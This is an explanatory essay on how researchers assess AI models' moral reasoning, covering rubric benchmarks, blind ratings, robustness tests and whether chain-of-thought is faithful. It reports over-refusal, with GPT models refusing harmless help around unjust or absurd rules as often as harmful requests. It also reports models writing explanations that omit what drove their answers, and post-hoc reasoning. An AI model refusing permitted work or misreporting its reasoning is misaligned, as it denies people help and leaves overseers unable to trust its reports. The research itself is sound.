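| Asked for justifications | 33 (48%) |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 (41%) |
| Judged the quality of the reasoning | 27 (39%) |
| Checked whether the justifications grounded the verdicts | 0 |

The reference answers came from crowd workers in some papers and from experts in others. In the 36 papers that required no justification, a model usually lost no points for reaching the right answer for an unsound reason. Nearly all the papers that assessed reasoning quality used human readers, who looked for qualities such as coherence and completeness.

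### Rating answers blind

In seven of the papers, people judged moral answers without knowing which ones came from a model, which researchers call a moral Turing test. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate the quality of moral evaluations, some by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants also tried to tell which were which. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, who found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. According to Snoswell and colleagues, raters in several such tests rated the models' answers as good as or better than the human ones.

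These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are old and few people would still be surprised that a language model can write a moral answer that readers like.

Hiding the source of an answer from raters is sensible because it limits the effect of their feelings about machines. If they then prefer the model's answer, they must value something in the text, which may be a consideration they hadn't thought of or just the way it reads. Seth Lazar, who has used such ratings himself, says in his essay for the Cosmos Institute that length and style often sway them. A blind rater also can't tell whether a model worked out its answer or copied it from an advice column.

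### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench*, which Chiu and colleagues released in October 2025, replaces readers' preferences with a marking scheme for each case. It works like this:

1. The researchers collected 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 59% of them the model advises somebody, and in the rest it must decide what to do itself. In one, for example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.
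2. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote between 20 and 49 criteria for each case. These describe what good reasoning about the case should include or avoid. A second expert reviewed each set.
3. The experts gave each criterion a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental.
4. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, reads a response and decides whether it meets each criterion.
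5. In effect, the response earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and every negative criterion it avoids. Its score is the percentage it earns of the total available.

In one of the dilemmas, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. With four invented criteria, the scoring might go as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Response | Points |
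|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the friend cooked out of affection | +3 | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Weighs honesty against the friend's feelings | +2 | Not met | 0 of 2 |
| Suggests something the user could say | +2 | Met | 2 of 2 |
| Advises mocking the meal in front of other guests | −3 | Avoided | 3 of 3 |

This response earns 8 out of 10 points, or 80%. None of the criteria settles whether the user should eat the meal, so two responses could reach opposite verdicts and both score well. To check that the real criteria were similarly neutral, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

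Chiu and colleagues scored the models' final answers but concentrated on their *thinking traces*, the intermediate text that reasoning models produce before they answer. (Some companies release only a summary of this text.) They tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on half of the cases. The table gives the percentage of criteria that the traces satisfied:

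| Type of criterion | Share of all criteria | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 13% | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Relating the considerations to each other logically | 24% | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 16% | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

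(The paper's discussion gives lower averages, including 41.5% for logical reasoning, but the averages here match its results for the individual models.)

The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, which is probably easier than meeting the other criteria because a model can do it by giving very little advice. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 82.5% of the criteria about harm but only 32.3% of those about helpfulness. The researchers found that its traces often discussed the considerations in general terms without proposing concrete steps.

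The models were weakest at relating considerations to each other. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to infer that students who relied on the tutor might think less independently and so do worse in an upcoming tournament.

Small models often beat larger ones from the same company. GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5 on all five types of criterion. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models may do more of their reasoning implicitly, while small ones have to spell it out. If so, the scores partly reflect how much a model writes down, and a model that reasons well without writing out its steps could lose marks.

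*MoReBench* can distinguish a verdict with good stated reasons from the same verdict with bad ones, which a test of verdicts alone can't do. It can't show that the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they produced the verdict, even when a model writes them before it answers. After a correction for length, models with better reasoning traces tended to give better final answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) and not statistically significant. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the traces produced the answers.

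### Letting the models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar argued in June 2026 that researchers had underestimated models, and their main target was *MoReBench*. Strong models typically score between 60% and 75% for their open-ended answers, but it is hard to tell whether that is bad without knowing how well people would do. The closest thing to a human result is the researchers' own check, in which good expert arguments of around 500 words also fell well short of a perfect score.

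Zhu and Lazar found that models score much higher for the criteria they write than for their answers. On the same 100 cases, GPT-5.4 scored 88% for its criteria and 68% for its answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89% and 71%. This may be partly because a list has room for points that an essay would leave out.

The models' criteria also included points that the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's criteria and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, and Zhu and Lazar concede that critics might not count all such points as moral considerations. On consequences, harms and benefits, the two sides were about even, with 878 extra points from the models and 917 from the philosophers.

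Their last argument is that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. Under the instructions for *MoReBench*, a criterion should describe something most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Together they changed 44% of the criteria. Some, for example, had required two things at once or required a model to make its point in a particular way. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

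GPT-5.4 helped rewrite the criteria by which it was also scored. There is little sign that it favoured itself, since its score rose by 19.6 points, close to the average rise of 18.4. The larger problem is that scores rise when criteria get easier. The increase shows that the original criteria were strict, but not that they were all too strict. A philosopher who wants a response to explain how a consideration affects its conclusion is asking for something important.

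On the revised test, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either very small models can analyse moral dilemmas almost as well as the best ones, or the test is now too easy to show the difference.

Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and say that a model could still fail in messier situations. They also say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. The results make it likely that the models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but one can know that and still decide on other grounds. Miss Not, for example, understood the evidence against Mr Mansour but convicted him because of his looks.

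### Noticing what matters

Test cases usually contain fewer irrelevant details than real situations. Someone who writes a short dilemma about a broken promise and leaves out the weather has already decided much of what matters. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information instead. They call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation *moral sensitivity*.

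*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) compared this ability in people and six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public responded to 12 published dilemmas. They listed the relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion and said what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any measure.

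The second experiment used 12 new stories, which contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three of the models did worse than the public at identifying relevant features, and two of those three also did worse at weighing them. The researchers estimated that raters would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice of features to a person's about 53% of the time in the first experiment, but only about 41% in the second. The other three models did about as well as the public on both tasks. The researchers were surprised that a group of professional philosophers also did about as well as the public.

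The irrelevant details may not be the whole explanation, because they appeared in different stories from the original 12 dilemmas. The models couldn't have seen these stories in training, and the stories had fewer words like "steal" or "lie" to show what mattered. Any of these changes could have made the models do worse.

Lazar, who worked on both experiments, says in his essay for the Cosmos Institute that 12 cases were too few. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 cases that his group has since built. A model first lists the morally relevant features of a clean version of a case. The researchers then add irrelevant details, distracting passages or a surrounding chat transcript, ask for the features again, and compare the two lists.

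This time the models identified substantially the same features in both versions, despite the distractions. Lazar doesn't name the leading models in his essay, but he says that a weak model with half a billion parameters did very badly on the noisy cases. He concludes that moral sensitivity in short written cases "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may be too easy to reveal the remaining weaknesses.

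The test also compares each model only with itself, so a model that overlooked the same important feature in both versions would still look robust. Its consistency would show only that the noise hadn't distracted it.

However, Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' *judgments* by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The two findings are compatible, because Lazar's group asked for features and Shaw and colleagues looked at judgments. A model might list the same features with and without a distraction and still change its verdict. In that case, something besides the listed features must have affected the verdict.

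### Changing what should not matter

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) provide more detailed evidence about verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways meant to leave the underlying conflict unchanged. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the fault lay with the writer, the other party, everyone or no one. For some posts, the researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict.

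| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (disagreement between repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| Added remarks meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Giving the post with no instructions at all | 55.0% |

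Trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than rerunning the same test, but retelling the story from another point of view changed them much more often. Point of view may be relevant, since readers can reasonably be wary of a person's own account of a quarrel. There is no similar justification for changing a verdict because the instructions have moved to another message.

The 55% figure is less certain. With no instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model sorted into verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of this advice, they agreed only 66% of the time, so sorting errors may account for some of the changes. Even so, the models blamed the writer in only 9.2% of cases when nobody asked them for a verdict, compared with 38.2% when they were asked. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may therefore get a much gentler response than the model's test results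 suggest.

In one of the posts, a man asked whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. He had questioned it because caffeine often made her very anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three of the four blamed him. His confidence doesn't change what he had said to her about the tea, though it may reveal something about his character.

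Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. Changing how they asked the question still altered 19.4% of the models' verdicts. In nearly half of the reasoning traces they examined, the model rechecked its conclusion, but verdicts were less stable in those cases. This is probably because ambiguous cases prompt more checking, not because checking makes verdicts less stable. All the models in this study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more stable.

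If moving the instructions changes a verdict, the verdict depended partly on something other than the quarrel. Such a test can therefore show that even a correct verdict had a bad basis. But stable verdicts can also have a bad basis, like those of the imaginary system that looks only for the word "secretly".

That is why Haas and colleagues recommend also changing details that do matter. Lazar describes such an experiment in his Cosmos Institute essay. He, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models to help people get around rules. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping would have harmed nobody. In the control cases, the models clearly ought to have refused.

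OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake by also helping with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the cases apart, though they too sometimes defended rules that didn't deserve defending.

A tester who saw only the control cases would have thought the GPT models had excellent judgment. They refused when they should have, but apparently not because the rule deserved respect, since they refused almost as often when it didn't. Comparing cases reveals this kind of right verdict for a bad reason without relying on the models' explanations. The experiment is less conclusive about Claude and Gemini, which may have responded to the injustice of a rule or to some other cue that tended to accompany it.

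## Whether the stated reasons produced the conclusion

When asked what a verdict rests on, people can give sincere answers that are wrong, though others usually believe them. Psychologists have been gathering evidence of this since the 1970s, and researchers now use similar methods on language models.

### How people explain their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described several small studies in which they varied something about a situation, measured its effect on what people did, and then asked those people for their reasons. In one study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position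 could have mattered, nearly all of them said no.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning the relevant pair doubled the chance that a student would give the word the researchers had in mind, from 10% to 20%. Students who answered "Tide" said that their mothers used it or that they liked the box, and hardly anybody mentioned the word pairs. These figures suggest that about half of the students who gave the expected word after learning the pair would have given it anyway, so their explanations may have been right. The experiment shows that the explanations as a whole left out the effect of the word pairs, but it can't identify which students were mistaken.

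Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't tell us how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because it is very widely cited but no experimental programme continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper may have chosen the last pair because it felt softer to her, and it may have felt softer because it came last. She would then have correctly stated the reason she acted on, without knowing why the pair felt softer.

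In a well-known study from around 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues interviewed students about a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many students called this wrong and gave reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, they gave up the reasons but kept the verdict. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and concluded that such verdicts come from intuition and that people come up with the reasons afterward. Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many participants don't believe the story's assurances. If a student still suspects that the siblings will suffer for it, the interviewer has told her not to use her reason but hasn't refuted it.

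### Defending an answer one did not give

A stronger test is whether people will give reasons for a choice they never made. In the first experiment of this kind, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

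Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Roughly half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as large-scale government surveillance of email. The participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. Two of those statements now meant the opposite. The originals were on a slip of paper that had stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participants turned the page, exposing the reversed versions underneath. A person who had strongly agreed that governments should *not* monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should.

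Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, even if saying only afterwards that something had seemed odd counts as noticing, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. When their original rating had been a 1 or a 9, they still missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Many participants then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

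Those arguments can't have produced the original answers, since they supported the opposite ones. It doesn't follow that people also invent their reasons when nobody has tampered with the form. A participant might have read the new sentence, found some merit in it and changed her mind without noticing. The experimenter also summed up her apparent view ("so you do agree that…?") before she explained it, which may have encouraged her to go along with it. But the experiment shows that people can defend a moral view sincerely and fluently without having reached it for the reasons they give.

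### Planting a hint or changing the written reasoning

Researchers can test language models in much the same way. One method is to add something to a question that shouldn't affect the answer and, if the answer changes, see whether the model mentions the addition. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic researchers reported a similar problem in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, also routinely wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

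If a hint changes the model's answer and the explanation omits it, the explanation is incomplete. But if the model mentions the hint, the tester has still learned nothing about influences she didn't plant.

A second method is to change the written reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Inserting a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer changed more than half of every model's answers on questions about anachronisms, although the models hardly needed written reasoning to answer those questions.

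Deleting the reasoning therefore shows whether the model could have answered without it, while corrupting the reasoning shows whether the model will follow it. Even if the model gives the same answer after the deletion, it may have relied on the reasoning when it was there. Klein used the same point to defend the lecturer who miscounted.

### Reading the answer in advance

A third method uses the model's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers. Cox and his colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model began to write its reasoning. They averaged them separately for the cases where it went on to answer "yes" and the cases where it answered "no", then subtracted one average from the other. They predicted the answer in a new case from how closely the model's activity matched this difference.

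The score for the predictions is the chance that the method would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models, and the last column gives the lowest and highest scores.

| Question | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | How well early activity predicted the answer |
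|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

The question about social behaviour is the closest to a moral one. The models' answers were almost perfectly predictable before they wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning didn't improve their accuracy. On the logic questions, the models seem to have worked out much of the answer as they wrote. On the sport questions, the answers were fairly predictable, but written reasoning still raised accuracy by nine points, so predictability alone doesn't show that reasoning has no effect.

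To test whether this early activity influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues shifted the model's activity while it wrote by adding or subtracting a multiple of the "yes minus no" difference. This changed answers more often than adding random numbers of the same overall size. They then sorted the reasoning behind the new, incorrect answers by the two tests of a sound argument, whether its premises were true and whether its conclusion followed from them. Some models invented a false premise, and one wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. Others gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

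These two results support different conclusions. The researchers kept pushing the model while it wrote its reasons, so they may have caused it to write the falsehood about Messi, from which it then inferred its answer. In that case the stated reason helped produce the answer. When the premises stayed true and only the answer changed, it is harder to believe that the answer came from them. The models were also very small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and when the researchers tried the method on a model trained to reason at length, they could rarely change its answers. So the experiment is good evidence that small models often decide on answers to simple social questions before writing their reasons, but it doesn't show that larger models do the same with hard moral problems.

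### Studies of moral reasoning itself

Kasat and colleagues collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that could save his wife. Other models sorted the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment at stage 1, through respect for rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. These models put 86% of the responses at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people. Even a model with 8 billion parameters averaged stage 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

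Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each model's reasoning with the action it chose. The two were fairly closely associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4.

This comparison is less informative than it sounds, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. Heinz might steal the drug because he fears his family's anger or because he thinks a life matters more than property, and he might refuse to steal it for equally good or bad reasons, so it isn't clear what makes refusing a stage 4 action. A better test would check whether a principle in the model's reasoning supports the action the model chose. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the principle produced the choice, since a model could choose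 first and then find a principle that fits.

Kasat and colleagues also see rigidity in the fact that models scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma. But someone can reason from principles about both theft and promises while paying close attention to how they differ. The researchers concede that the highest stages resemble what developers train models to write, that the judges had similar training, and that studies of behaviour can't prove their explanation. They have shown that models talk like Kohlberg's most advanced reasoners, which makes the way models talk poor evidence of how they decide.

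*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) examines how reasoning develops from step to step. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each judged about 1,200 situations in four written steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step drew on each. From one step to the next, the theory with the most points changed 55–58% of the time, and only 16–18% of responses kept the same one throughout.

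The models may have switched between theories for reasons other than rationalisation. The leading theory typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could change which one led. The third step also told the models to consider several perspectives. Switching may also have helped. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, step-by-step answers were 60.8% accurate when the models could draw on any theory and 53.4% accurate when they had to stick to one.

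The scoring model and human annotators disagreed about whether the switches were justified. The model rated each response from 0 to 1 on how well it justified its switches, with an automatic 1 for responses that had none. Llama's average was 0.191. Since 17.7% of its responses had no switches, the rest must have averaged less than 0.02, so the model accepted almost none of their switches. Human annotators reviewed a sample of switches from the study and called them logically justified in 94.4% of their judgments. Because the disagreement is so large, the automatic scores are weak evidence of whether the reasoning was good.

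Huang and colleagues also found that responses that switched between theories were easier to overturn. They tried three kinds of persuasion on 20 responses that kept to one theory and 20 that didn't. The models changed their judgment in 68.3% of the attempts on the first group and 88.3% of those on the second. This suggests that switching may go with a weakly held verdict, but 40 responses are very few, and one kind of persuasion accounted for most of the difference. Attempts to influence the switching from inside the model strengthened the link between consistency and accuracy in one model and removed it in the other.

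### Correct answers with flawed steps

Even if a model's reasoning did produce its answer, the reasoning may be bad. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) separates whether a reasoning step reflects how the model decided from whether it agrees with the documents the model was supposed to use, since either can be true without the other.

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that he counted as flawed. In his example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is correct, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16. Either two mistakes cancelled out, or the model already had the answer and wrote the arithmetic to fit it.

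The percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is scored. Other models gave each step 1 point if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and Advani counted a response as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A response with one wrong step and three correct ones averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, but the same mistake among five correct steps gives an average of 0.83 and passes, even if it matters just as much.

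*GRACE* contains a similar figure. Of the responses with at least one step that the source text didn't support, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This is easily mistaken for the share of correct answers that had such a step, which also depends on how many responses contain one. Suppose half of the responses with an unsupported step are correct, and 90% of the others are. If 20 out of 100 responses contain such a step, then 10 of the 82 correct answers, or 12%, have one. If 60 do, the share is 30 out of 66, or 45%.

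Pham and colleagues also chose their 437 test responses because automatic judges had disagreed about them, so ordinary responses may contain fewer flaws. They counted a step as flawed if it relied on outside knowledge, even if it was true. Their comparison of models is more useful. About 44% of the steps by models with 7–14 billion parameters were unsupported, compared with 24% for models with 27–35 billion. Larger models may therefore reason better as well as answer better, although GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of unsupported steps, at 58%.

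Rewarding a model only for correct answers can improve its answers while making its reasoning less well supported. When Pham and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters this way, its answers improved, but the share of its reasoning steps that were supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%, according to one automatic judge. When they also rewarded supported steps, that share rose to 74.6% and the answers improved further. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but for one with 4 billion, the share did not fall when they rewarded only correct answers.

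### Errors that the answer uses

Reasoning models later abandon many of their mistakes, so counting flawed steps doesn't show how many affected the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps in written reasoning rely on which earlier ones. When three reasoning models worked on mathematics and science problems, 79.6% of their incorrect steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% led to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

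Suppose a model has to say whether a woman may break a promise to meet a friend so that she can drive an injured stranger to hospital. In one response, it writes that promises to friends aren't binding, corrects itself, and concludes that she may break this one because the stranger's injury is urgent. In another, it writes that promises to friends aren't binding and concludes that she may therefore break it. Both responses contain the same false sentence and reach the same correct verdict. The first still contains a good argument if that sentence is deleted. The second is unsound because its conclusion rests only on that sentence, and the same argument would allow her to skip the meeting to watch television.

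An assessor should therefore largely forgive the mistake in the first response and reject the argument in the second. The assessor should still note the forgiven mistake, since a model that often makes such mistakes may not always catch them. An error that the answer uses may still be harmless if it is too small to change the conclusion, as with the lecturer's handouts. The false assumption in a proof by contradiction isn't a mistake at all, because the proof makes it deliberately to show that it can't be true.

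Lee and colleagues inferred from the text which steps an answer relied on, and this may not match how the model produced the answer. They compared their maps with a measure that hides one step from the model and records how much its later steps change. That measure predicted the connections in the text little better than a rule that links each step to the ones just before it. So a model might write "that's wrong" about a claim and still be influenced by it. It might also appear to infer its verdict from a bad principle when it had already reached the verdict. The bad argument would then be little evidence of why the model reached that verdict.

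### What an assessor can do

Nisbett and Wilson discovered that position mattered by comparing the shoppers' choices, without needing their explanations. An assessor can do the same by varying the details of a case, as Haas and colleagues recommend, and the model's explanation gives her a hypothesis to test. If the model's stated reason for judging that a landlord acted wrongly is that he gave his tenant no notice, its judgment should usually be less harsh when he did give notice, and the tenant's job shouldn't affect it.

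Suppose she writes 25 eviction stories, each in four versions, and makes sure nothing else in them makes the eviction wrong. The invented results below show how often the model's answer is that the landlord acted wrongly.

| | The tenant is a nurse | The tenant is unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 24 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Proper notice | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |

The model condemned the landlord in 33 of the 50 stories without notice and 29 of the 50 with it, a difference of 8 percentage points. It condemned the landlord in 46 of the 50 stories about nurses and 16 of the 50 about unemployed tenants, a difference of 60 points. The model's first verdict, about a nurse who got no notice, was correct, and so was the principle it stated. But the tenant's job influenced the verdicts far more than notice did. Notice may have had no effect, since rerunning a test can change some verdicts, as van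 Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

She has to keep other wrongs out of the stories, for the same reason that the juror with two bases was hard to classify. If the landlord had also stolen the deposit, the model might rightly condemn him whether or not he gave notice. She might then conclude from the unchanged verdict that notice played no part, when it was one of two sufficient reasons. She also needs to vary the features that the model doesn't mention.

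The results can also count in a model's favour. If its verdicts vary closely with the notice and not with the tenant's job, they probably have a good basis even when its explanations are muddled, as the experienced mushroom picker's identifications do.

Someone who has asked a model a single question can't run a hundred variations on it to test whether the stated argument produced the conclusion. But she can assess the argument herself, and if it is good, she can base her own belief on it even if the model reached its conclusion some other way.
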